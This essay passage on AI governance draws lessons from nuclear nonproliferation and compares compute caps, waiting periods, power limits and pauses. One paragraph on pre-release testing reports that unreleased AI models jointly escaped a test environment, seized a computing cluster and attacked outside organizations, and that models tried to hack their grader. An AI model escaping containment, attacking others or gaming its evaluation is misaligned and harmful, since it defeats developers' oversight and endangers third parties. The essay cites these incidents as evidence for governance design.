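Six of the ten countries that have built nuclear weapons had them before the NPT came into force in 1970, if Israel built its first in the late 1960s, as most historians think. Only four have acquired them in the five and a half decades since. This slowdown would fit a treaty that worked, but it would also fit if the countries that most wanted a bomb had built one early.

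### What membership in the treaty changed

Nearly every country without nuclear weapons belongs to the NPT, but countries choose whether to join, so this could be true even if the treaty had no effect. In a companion article, *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, Bressler illustrates the problem with hypothetical countries. One never wanted a bomb, so it signs and receives civilian nuclear technology. Another wants a bomb but signs under pressure from its allies, and inspections and the threat of sanctions then block its plans. In a third, one government signs, and a later one regrets it but cannot leave without revealing its intentions. The treaty makes no difference in the first country and a large difference in the other two. An outside researcher can't tell them apart, because a government that wants a bomb will pretend it doesn't.

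This selection problem may help explain why the statistical studies disagree. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tabulated 13 of them. Six found less proliferation among NPT members, while the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Lupu then tried to correct for selection. They used a number of variables to estimate how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, then matched country-years (one country in one year) that looked very similar, except that one country had joined and the other had not. If the variables capture how much each government wanted nuclear weapons, any remaining difference between the matched country-years should be the effect of membership. Bressler reports that the annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members, a nearly sixfold difference.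 Membership also made countries less likely to acquire a weapon.

The two percentages are regression estimates from a matched sample, so they don't give the odds for an average country, which has never come close to starting a weapons program. They also depend on how well the variables capture a government's secret intentions. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge that their measure is imperfect. Their tests suggest that an unmeasured factor would need quite a large effect to reverse the finding, though a smaller one could still account for part of the gap. Proliferation is also so rare that reclassifying a few events can change the results of studies like this. Bressler considers the study the most credible statistical answer so far, but suspects that the question may be impossible to settle with data. It seems reasonable to conclude that the treaty lowered the odds of proliferation, though by an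 unknown amount.

There is some evidence on how the treaty has worked. Bressler notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea withdrew before its first test. Inspections gave other governments information that they acted on with sanctions and threats, and inspectors later confirmed that some violators had disarmed. The treaty may also give companies that run nuclear power plants a reason to favor compliance, since they would lose business if their government broke it. Pessimists reply that the treaty has no means of enforcement and will not hold back a state that fears for its survival. Its text does lack a means of enforcement, but the governments that enforce it still need to know where to apply pressure.

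Even if the selection objection were entirely right, and only states that already meant to comply had joined, the treaty could still have been useful. Kaplow (2015) argues that when several agreements each attract only such states, a state's record of joining them shows others what it wants. In an assurance game, that information could help. But a similar agreement would be a weak basis for limiting AI if only developers with no plans to train the largest models signed it.

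### Allies, suppliers and superpowers

Historians and political scientists have offered other explanations for the small number of nuclear states. Cost is the simplest, but it can't be the whole explanation because dozens of countries could afford a bomb. Protection by an ally is a better candidate. The United States promised to defend countries such as West Germany and South Korea, which reduced their need for nuclear weapons, and also pressured them not to build any. Bell and colleagues (2023) credit the United States with coercing or persuading West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan to give up their programs, and with persuading Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to give up the weapons left in their territory after the Cold War.

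Another explanation, from *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, is that fewer countries can get what they need for a weapons program when the suppliers of nuclear technology act as a cartel. Such a cartel is harder to maintain when several great powers compete intensely.

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the regime depends on both voluntary compliance and coercion. Scholars had described it either as a grand bargain, which most states accept because it suits them, or as a cartel run by the nuclear powers. Their game-theoretic model implies that neither could work without the other. The superpowers have to coerce some states into complying, but coercion is burdensome, and they can sustain it only if most states comply voluntarily. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore had to collude, despite being enemies.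 Coe and Vaynman trace the superpowers' willingness to do so to their early experience of proliferation, which had disrupted their alliances. They document the collusion in the negotiation of the NPT, and test the theory on data about how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. Contrary to earlier studies, they conclude that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation.

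*Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017) collects scholars' responses to this and related work. Hal Brands points out that an ordinary member country can give up the bomb more easily if it expects the great powers to stop its neighbors from getting one, because it won't end up at a disadvantage. Leopoldo Nuti thinks that Coe and Vaynman neglect the wider Cold War. In his view, the superpowers reached agreement because each could by then destroy the other, and because Moscow worried about a nuclear-armed West Germany. Nuti adds that when nonproliferation conflicted with a larger strategic aim, both governments put the larger aim first. Brands's review gives an example from Harold Brown, the US defense secretary under President Carter, who said of the American objection to Pakistan's nuclear program that "we will now set that aside for the time being."

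Superpower collusion also doesn't easily explain events after the Soviet Union collapsed. Bressler observes that China, France, Argentina and Brazil all joined the treaty after the Cold War, and that in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. *A subtle call to greatness* attributes the extension to American dominance, describing how the US delegation outmaneuvered its opponents at the conference. One dominant power may therefore be able to do what two colluding ones did, though neither arrangement describes today's world very well.

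These explanations overlap with the treaty's effect because American pressure often meant getting a country to sign, and the inspections that followed made the pressure easier to keep up. If pressure made a country both join the treaty and drop its program, that would appear in Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate as an effect of joining, unless their variables captured the pressure. An AI treaty copied from the NPT would probably achieve much less than the NPT did unless the United States and China were both willing to enforce it on others, including their own friends and companies.

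### The regime in 2026

Cooperation among the great powers has weakened badly. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, cites Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear buildup as the main obstacles to extending it. In March, President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would also enlarge its arsenal. These developments make the five recognized nuclear powers' promise to negotiate toward disarmament look increasingly empty, though they don't create a new nuclear state.

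Members of the NPT meet about every five years to review it. The 2026 conference ended on May 22 without an agreed document, as the previous two had. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes the breakdown to references to Iran's nuclear program that the United States insisted on including. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear powers for resisting serious talk of disarmament. The treaty remains in force, but experts cited in Arab News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail* thought it would lose legitimacy.

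Iran, a treaty member, is the most pressing case. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities in June 2025. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that Iran has not let inspectors return to them since, and that on November 19, 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany jointly accused Iran of "stonewalling". The four governments also warned that nobody has verified what happened to Iran's enriched uranium, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026).

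In 2025 Iran declared a uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), citing a confidential report of November 13, says the agency is "increasingly concerned" that it still cannot inspect the plant. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) adds that the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. The attacks wrecked Iran's other enrichment plants but left inspectors with less access than before, and it is still unclear whether Iran could build a bomb.

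If Coe and Vaynman are right, these troubles should eventually lead to more nuclear states, because the enforcement they consider essential is breaking down. The Quincy Institute, a think tank, says Russia and China now undermine sanctions they once supported. But the treaty could survive a long period of great-power hostility if states now comply for other reasons, such as habit or a general preference for living without the bomb. We can't tell which view is right from the current number of nuclear states. No state has acquired nuclear weapons since North Korea, which held its first test in 2006, but weapons programs take years, and much of the breakdown is recent.

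### What AI researchers draw from nuclear history

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed the scholarly use of this history. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language work that combined AI with terms such as "arms control", "IAEA" and "nonproliferation", and then followed up the reference lists. The 43 works that remained all draw explicitly on the nuclear domain to say something about governing AI. Hatz sorts them into four problem areas:

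- Work on the early development of a technology looks mostly at the late 1930s and the 1940s. One lesson concerns secrecy. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, so an AI developer shouldn't count on a secret lead that would leave time for safety work at the end.
- Work on international security borrows ideas about strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter one another from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening each other's AI infrastructure.
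- Work on international institutions and agreements often discusses an "IAEA for AI", though most of it also stresses the limits of that model. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an "NPT+" that would allow a limited spread of advanced AI, with rules on its use and a sharing of its benefits.
- Work on domestic safety regulation turns to nuclear power plants. One proposal would make developers show that certain risks stay below thresholds set in advance. Another would adapt the special liability rules for nuclear accidents.

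The second and third areas matter most for mutual restraint. A country can regulate its own AI companies without waiting for other countries, as it does with reactors, although it may worry about losing business.

Hatz disagrees with the common criticism that AI and nuclear weapons are too different for such comparisons to be useful, because most of the ways researchers use nuclear history don't require close similarity. Researchers can draw on it for concepts to describe a strategic rivalry, including how the AI rivalry differs. They can also learn from its warnings and from discovering that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Governments once seriously discussed putting all dangerous nuclear activities under international control, which makes equally ambitious proposals for AI easier to raise.

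The review's method favors this conclusion. Hatz excluded works that discuss the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case, and works that make no recommendation for AI. People who consider the comparison worthless rarely write studies that meet these criteria, much as countries set on having a bomb rarely joined the NPT. The review is therefore good evidence of how researchers use nuclear history, but much weaker evidence that the lessons they draw are correct. Some of the reviewed works also point out that there is only one nuclear history, and nobody can rerun it with a different policy.

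Hatz's argument still holds for many lessons, and a designer can sort the lessons by what they depend on. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz covers, conclude from the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control, that rivals will reject an agreement that locks in one country's lead. That lesson depends on how governments behave, so it should carry over. A lesson about how quickly inspectors notice missing uranium depends on the properties of uranium, so it has to be worked out again for chips and software.

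### Where the comparison breaks down

One mismatch is in the NPT's terms more than in the technology. The treaty let the five recognized nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons, while a compute cap or a pause would require the leaders in AI to stop. The treaties that limited American and Soviet or Russian arsenals are closer precedents, and the last of those has just expired. The NPT is a better guide to the later problem of keeping additional countries and companies from doing what the leaders have agreed not to do.

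Hatz also collects differences between the technologies themselves. Critics most often point out that AI is a general-purpose technology used throughout the economy, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware. This makes it harder to decide what parties should refrain from doing. The NPT could forbid bombs and still encourage power plants, but the overlap has caused constant trouble because a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for weapons. The overlap is much greater with AI, where a single training run may produce a model that is better at both programming and hacking. A narrow ban may miss the danger, while a broad one makes every party give up more and so gives each a stronger reason to cheat. Hickey, whose work Hatz also reviews, studied the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and concluded that verification depends on being able to tell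 permitted systems from restricted ones. AI developers could work on making that possible before any treaty exists.

Deciding who should be party to an AI agreement is harder because private companies are prominent developers. Governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start and could commit themselves directly. An AI treaty would bind states, which would then have to control companies that know more about the technology than they do. A company could break the agreement without its government's knowledge, and the other parties would have to decide whether to punish that government. Perry World House considers this obstacle overstated, because commercial standards and testing practices are already partly public and negotiators can refer to them more easily than to classified programs. That helps with writing the rules, but a company's most advanced unreleased models may be as secret as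 a weapons program.

Perry World House also plays down the speed of AI progress, arguing that armed forces take years to absorb a new capability. This argument is sensible for military uses of AI, which are its subject, but it is less reassuring for a cap or a pause, because the danger could come from a system that is still inside the company that trained it.

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, have no direct nuclear parallel, because anyone who obtains the file containing them can copy it and run the model without repeating the training. Sastry and colleagues warn that releasing weights could undermine controls on hardware. Copying also makes violations particularly hard to remedy. After Libya renounced its nuclear program in 2003, the IAEA could oversee its return to compliance because inspectors can find and remove physical equipment and uranium. A government that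 promised to delete a forbidden model could not easily prove that it had kept no copy. An agreement therefore has to prevent the training run or stop it early, since a later penalty may change behavior but won't recover the model.

AI also lacks a demonstration of harm that everyone accepts. Hiroshima showed what an atomic bomb would do to a city, but governments and experts still disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. This mainly makes it harder to start working toward an agreement, but a government that sees little danger will also want more in return for holding back. However, a demonstration may have only a limited effect. The Baruch Plan failed soon after Hiroshima, and countries did not sign the NPT until 1968. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in keeping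 the bomb from spreading. Agreement on AI might similarly depend less on a disaster than on the United States and China each concluding that it could not win a race safely.

A numerical limit is harder to maintain when the capability it restricts keeps getting cheaper to develop. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium as enough for a bomb, and that amount changes little from year to year. But the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability shrinks as developers find better training methods, and the price of compute falls as chips improve. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute requirement halves every year. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would block a dangerous capability that takes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. In a year the capability would fit under the cap, and in five years it would take only about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The parties would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction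 would affect smaller companies and poorer countries that had no part in the original deal. Each reduction would also reopen negotiations over terms, which Fearon considers a serious obstacle to cooperation even when the parties have to agree only once.

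## Choosing what AI developers would refrain from

An agreement has to specify what it forbids. For AI, that could be a particular use, the release of an untested model, the construction of a data center, a large training run or all further development. The choice determines what inspectors would look for and how much each party would give up.

A good line between permitted and forbidden acts has four properties. It is far enough from the danger that other parties can respond when someone crosses it. Outsiders can observe the crossing. It keeps a party from getting most of the way to the danger by lawful steps and then rushing the rest. It also permits valued uses, which limits the temptation to cheat. The first and last properties conflict, since a line further from the danger usually forbids more harmless activity.

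### Where nuclear negotiators drew the line

The NPT forbids most of its members to make a bomb, but a government could assemble one in a building that no satellite would notice. Inspectors therefore concentrate on fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear weapon needs. Making enough of either takes large industrial plants, so a limit on fissile material applies before a bomb is built and is easier to monitor. The limit also allows for nuclear power, because most reactors run on uranium enriched to 3–5%, while weapons typically use about 90%.

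The weakness is that the NPT sets no ceiling on enrichment, so a country can lawfully do most of the work of producing uranium for a bomb. The early stages of enrichment take the most effort because they remove most of the unwanted material. A country that has enriched uranium to 5% has already done roughly 70% of the work of reaching weapons grade, and at 20% it has done about 90%.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran added a 3.67% ceiling on uranium enrichment for 15 years and a 300-kilogram limit on Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium. Its negotiators had *breakout time* in mind. This is how long a party that stops complying with an agreement would need to get what the agreement was meant to deny it. American officials estimated that the deal lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to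 60%.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union spent years negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Explosions in the air, in space or under water leave traces that other countries can detect from far away, but a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to settle doubtful cases, and the Soviet Union would accept two or three. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 avoided the dispute by allowing underground tests whose radioactive debris stayed within the testing country's borders.

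The treaty ended the superpowers' atmospheric tests and the fallout that had alarmed the public, but it did little to slow the development of weapons. The negotiators had chosen a limit they could verify, and weapons designers shifted to the underground tests it still allowed. Each superpower conducted well over half of its tests after signing the treaty, nearly all of them underground. India, also a party, exploded its first nuclear device underground in 1974 without violating the treaty.

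Also in 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite this limit as a precedent for numerical caps on AI training, because a number prevents disputes over the meaning of words. But measurements can still be disputed. Estimates of an explosion's size depended on the surrounding rock, and the United States repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. The treaty came into force only in 1990, after the two sides agreed on better ways to measure explosions.

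### Bans on dangerous uses and tests before release

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay that began the current debate on pacing, Amodei proposed that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list the essay's four levels of international agreement, which run from the most feasible to the hardest:

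1. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons or letting users make them.
2. Testing of models before release for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, possibly through a global standards body.
3. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.
4. Full pacing or a pause, in which governments substantially limit the overall rate of AI development.

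A ban on dangerous uses is the easiest to accept because it restricts little. Governments can agree that nobody should use AI to design a plague while disagreeing about almost everything else, and every other use of the same model stays lawful. But compliance is hard to observe, and the ban applies only once somebody is already doing the dangerous thing. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has the same defect. It forbids an entire class of weapons but provides no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons program for years after joining.

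A ban could instead apply to a capability, so that no developer may offer a model that gives an amateur substantial help with a biological weapon. Such a ban would apply before anyone misuses the model. However, developers discover most capabilities by testing a finished model, and knowledge useful for designing vaccines overlaps with knowledge useful for designing pathogens.

Testing before release turns such a ban into a procedure. A developer's plan to release a model triggers the tests, and the model stays off the market until it passes. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for governments to have the legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments. Axios expected critics to say that Anthropic was seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

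Release is a convenient trigger because it is public, but a model can cause harm before it is released. In July 2026, several instances of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of an isolated test environment. According to Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, they took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside organizations, including the AI company Hugging Face. A rule about releases would not have prevented this. Amodei adds that the models tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance, which is a reason to doubt test results as well.

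Amodei's proposals for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, would apply restrictions earlier in development. Parekh (2026) summarizes the details in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Government testers or licensed third parties could block internal training as well as releases. The proposals also include a speed limit on self-improvement, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and capability thresholds that would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not improved to match their capabilities.

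Capability thresholds come closest to targeting the danger, but they are also the hardest to apply. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities, but they reject the idea because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. A regulator who blocked a training run on these grounds would be acting on a forecast, which the developer could dispute with its own.

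### A wait before a new model works on its successor

Under the speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), though Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days. The company could keep using its older models for research during the wait. Under Anthropic's version, it could also use the new model for safety and security work.

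A waiting period would restrict developers much less than a pause. Amodei argues that slowing self-improvement from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage and may greatly improve safety. The essay compares this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent. In terms of the payoff table, a waiting period is supposed to remove much of the danger while letting each party keep most of what it gains from racing.

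How much a waiting period would slow progress is disputed. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might speed up its own development. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had hoped that pacing might buy "an extra year or two". The effect is small because research continues during the wait with the best AI system already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

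A waiting period would do little to slow steady improvement but considerably more to slow sudden jumps. Suppose a new model would make research 20% faster. In a 60-day wait, researchers with the old model do as much as they would have done in 50 days with the new one, so they lose 10 days. If the new model would triple the speed of research, they lose 40 days. A wait therefore fits Amodei's stated aim of keeping self-improvement from accelerating out of control, but it is a poor way to gain years for safety research.

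A company could also stay within the rule and lose less than these figures suggest. It could train a series of models that each fall just short of "significantly more capable", or put an unfinished model to work before training officially ends. It could call capabilities research safety work, and sometimes that would be accurate, because the two are entangled, as Blomquist and colleagues describe. Satellite images can't show which model a researcher is using, so checking any of this would take people or software inside the company.

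Fist and Khan propose specifying which automated AI research activities are likely to pose severe risks, with thresholds based on careful analysis, and restricting them only if the need arises. Companies would shift people and computers to applying AI, defending against its misuse, and making further automation safer. Like Wagman's warning signs, thresholds set in advance could appeal to people who disagree about the danger. But Fist and Khan leave open which activities to restrict and whether to judge them by speed or by the capability they produce. They also acknowledge that policymakers might have little time to decide.

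### Limits on data-center power

Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centers they build. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Inspectors could monitor data centers of that size much more easily than research, because the buildings are visible from space and give off a great deal of heat. A government could hardly build one in secret. The limit would apply only to new construction, so companies could use the data centers they already had however they liked.

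The proposal depends on the claim that recursive self-improvement needs massive additions of computing capacity, so even a coarse limit would delay it considerably. If that is right, both countries could begin quickly and work out more detailed rules later. Other countries could join and might receive permission to build more capacity to serve their own populations.

Even if developers stopped building data centers, they could still use the existing ones to develop dangerous AI. Suppose each Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, takes 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. A gigawatt would then power about 700,000 of them. At 40% of their maximum speed, they would complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about four days. A company could also move chips from serving customers to research, so that the public would have less AI but frontier development would continue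 almost as fast. Replacing old chips with more efficient ones would also yield more compute from the same power.

A power limit also often restrains the wrong activity. Fist and Khan criticize a recently proposed ban on AI data centers because it would slow research and keep new compute from contributing to economic growth or solving social problems. A hospital that wants to run an existing model would have to compete for power with a laboratory training a dangerous one. A power limit therefore works best as a temporary measure, or as a backstop that limits how fast a party could break out of a more precise agreement.

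### Compute caps and the MIRI draft

A compute cap limits the compute used in a training run. Developers can calculate that amount before starting a run, so the rule can take effect before a dangerous model exists. People would remain free to use existing models. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed an early version in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023). Their proposal's main provision is a worldwide ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of compute, and it leaves the creation of an enforcement agency to further negotiations.

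The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is much more detailed. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which the authors think could take decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would apply these limits:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
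| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors on site, approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the coalition grants an exemption |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The last row covers models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. The coalition can't recall those models, so it would try to stop people from making large improvements to them.

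The draft closes some loopholes. Chips can perform more operations per second when they use less precise numbers, so a developer might try to disguise a large run by changing the precision. The draft therefore counts the actual operations or their equivalent at a standard precision, whichever is higher. It also presumes that any unauthorized development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove a developer's intent.

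Parties would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s into declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Even at their full theoretical speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the 10²² threshold and two years to reach 10²⁴. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s, running at 40% of full speed, would reach 10²⁴ in about a month. Enforcing the training limit therefore depends heavily on finding clusters of intermediate size.

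The agreement would also restrict research, because better methods can make up for less compute. The restrictions would cover work that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or reduce the compute needed to train it, training methods that would work outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips and ways of making them. The coalition's technical body would classify each activity as either banned or controlled, which means that governments must monitor it. Parties could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate models and other specific applications would remain lawful, and the technical body could allow exceptions to the training limits for purposes such as self-driving cars and medicine.

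Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up beneficial AI capabilities and the American technological lead, impose losses on industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create powers that a government could abuse. They argue that racing also poses a greater risk of abuse of power, because it could leave a handful of people in control of a superintelligence.

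Scher and colleagues also describe how the plan could fail technically. It leaves the world's AI chips in working order, which shortens breakout time. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. The plan also assumes that advances in AI will keep requiring large training runs. They saw early signs that this is changing in models that improve their answers by using more compute when they run. A cap on training doesn't limit that use of compute, just as the 1963 treaty didn't limit underground tests.

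Timing is also a problem. The draft is designed to take effect before anyone has trained a model that is dangerous just to run, or one that can do much of AI research by itself. After that, the coalition would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. Scher and colleagues thought in November 2025 that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. If governments adopted the draft today, they would probably need to add some of the controls on use that Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid.

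Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten propose a conditional AI safety treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Developers above a compute threshold would face audits of their models, security and management rather than a ban. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Governments would give up much less than under the MIRI draft, since a large training run that passed its audits could proceed. But they would have to trust auditors to recognize danger in time, and one party's auditors might approve a model that another party's would stop. The MIRI draft relies less on judgments about particular models, but it would forbid many models that would have been safe.

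### A full halt

A full halt would ban all work that makes general-purpose AI more capable, at any scale. It could begin on a set date or after a warning sign, and people could keep using existing models. The MIRI draft would have nearly the same effect on frontier AI, though it would still allow monitored training at smaller scales.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues on behalf of the AI Futures Project for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. The United States would pause first, to gain time and show China it was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

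Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and safe development is possible. This disagreement is partly about how hard the safety problem is. If a year or two of extra work would solve most of it, a waiting period plus some domestic rules might provide nearly enough time. If solving it takes decades, as Scher and colleagues think it might, every option short of a cap with research bans is too weak.

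A halt on training would simplify inspection, because any large training run would be a violation and inspectors would not need to measure its size or judge the resulting model. But developers constantly update existing models to correct errors and fix security flaws, and a strict halt would forbid many of those updates. An exception for maintenance would again require inspectors to distinguish permitted training from forbidden training.

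A halt also gives each party the most to gain from cheating, because its rivals are standing still. The parties need to know when the halt ends, and Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems (problems in making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), an established consensus that the methods work for superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. An impatient government could claim that the conditions had been met, and no measurement would settle the argument.

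### How a compute cap erodes

A fixed cap loosens faster when training methods improve faster. Ho and colleagues (2024), whose estimate Scher and colleagues use, found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had been falling to about a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow performance that once required 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one year, and 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two.

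The rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues gave a range from a little under twofold to a little over fivefold a year, and in January 2025 Amodei guessed about fourfold. More recently, The Straits Times reported that the evaluation organization METR had found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That finding concerns the models' overall improvement, but if AI help doubled the speed of algorithmic progress alone, each year would bring two years' worth, or a ninefold reduction. The table shows what a fixed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would then allow, expressed as the compute that the same capability needed when the cap began.

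| Yearly reduction in compute needed | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| Fourfold | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Ninefold | 9 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 × 10²⁷ |

The MIRI draft has already lost some of its margin in this way. When Scher and colleagues chose a cap of 10²⁴, they noted that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, had used about 3 × 10²⁴. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, a developer could match that model in December 2026 with about 7 × 10²³, which is under the cap. Scher and colleagues expected this and set the cap low to allow for it.

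Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. That equals almost two years of average progress, and the parties to an agreement might have little warning of the next such invention.

Some evidence suggests that a low cap would erode more slowly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) found that much of the historical gain in algorithmic efficiency came from methods whose advantage grows with compute, so small models had improved far more slowly than the usual estimates suggest. If this holds for future methods, developers limited to less than 10²⁴ FLOP would gain less from each discovery than developers at the frontier do. A designer couldn't rely on this, though, because a cap would give every researcher a strong reason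 to look for methods that work well at small scale.

One response is to lower the cap as methods improve. If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, the parties would have to cut a 10²⁴ cap to about 10²³ after two years and about 10²² after four. By then the ban would cover training runs that 16 H100s could complete in about nine days, so it would affect universities, hospitals and small companies. The parties would also have to lower the cluster limit. An undeclared group of 16 H100s running at full speed needs two years to train a 10²⁴ model today, but with methods two years better, it could match that model in about 81 days. Scher and colleagues warn that inspectors would eventually have to monitor consumer computers, which they consider morally undesirable even if possible.

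Each reduction also needs someone with the authority to make it. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The United States and China would be the council's first members, and either could refuse approval. A government that benefited from the looser limit could therefore let a reduction lapse by doing nothing. A safer design would schedule the reductions in the original agreement and require both governments' consent to stop them. That would avoid some of the repeated bargaining that worries Fearon, although the parties would have to agree on a forecast of progress at the start.

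The other response is to slow the erosion by banning the research that causes it. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but consider it unavoidable, because capability depends on both compute and methods, and if only one is limited, the other can still grow. If research bans succeeded, the cap could stay high enough not to affect ordinary users.

The legal precedents for restricting technical information are mixed. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret in the United States from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this is constitutional. It might have done so in 1979, when the government sued to stop a magazine from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case. The United States also used arms-export rules to restrict cryptography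 until 1996, by which time strong encryption software had spread around the world.

A research ban would also be broad. A method that trains a medical model with half the data may do the same for a general-purpose model, and a technique for understanding why a model misbehaves may help its developers make it more capable. Someone would have to rule on thousands of such cases, and researchers would avoid some harmless topics for fear of breaking the ban. Scher and colleagues also concede that a handful of people with ordinary computers could work on alternatives to today's methods undetected. A cap that depends on a research ban would therefore have to restrain anyone who could devise a good enough method, while a cap alone has to restrain only those who can afford large training runs.

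## Deciding who has to take part

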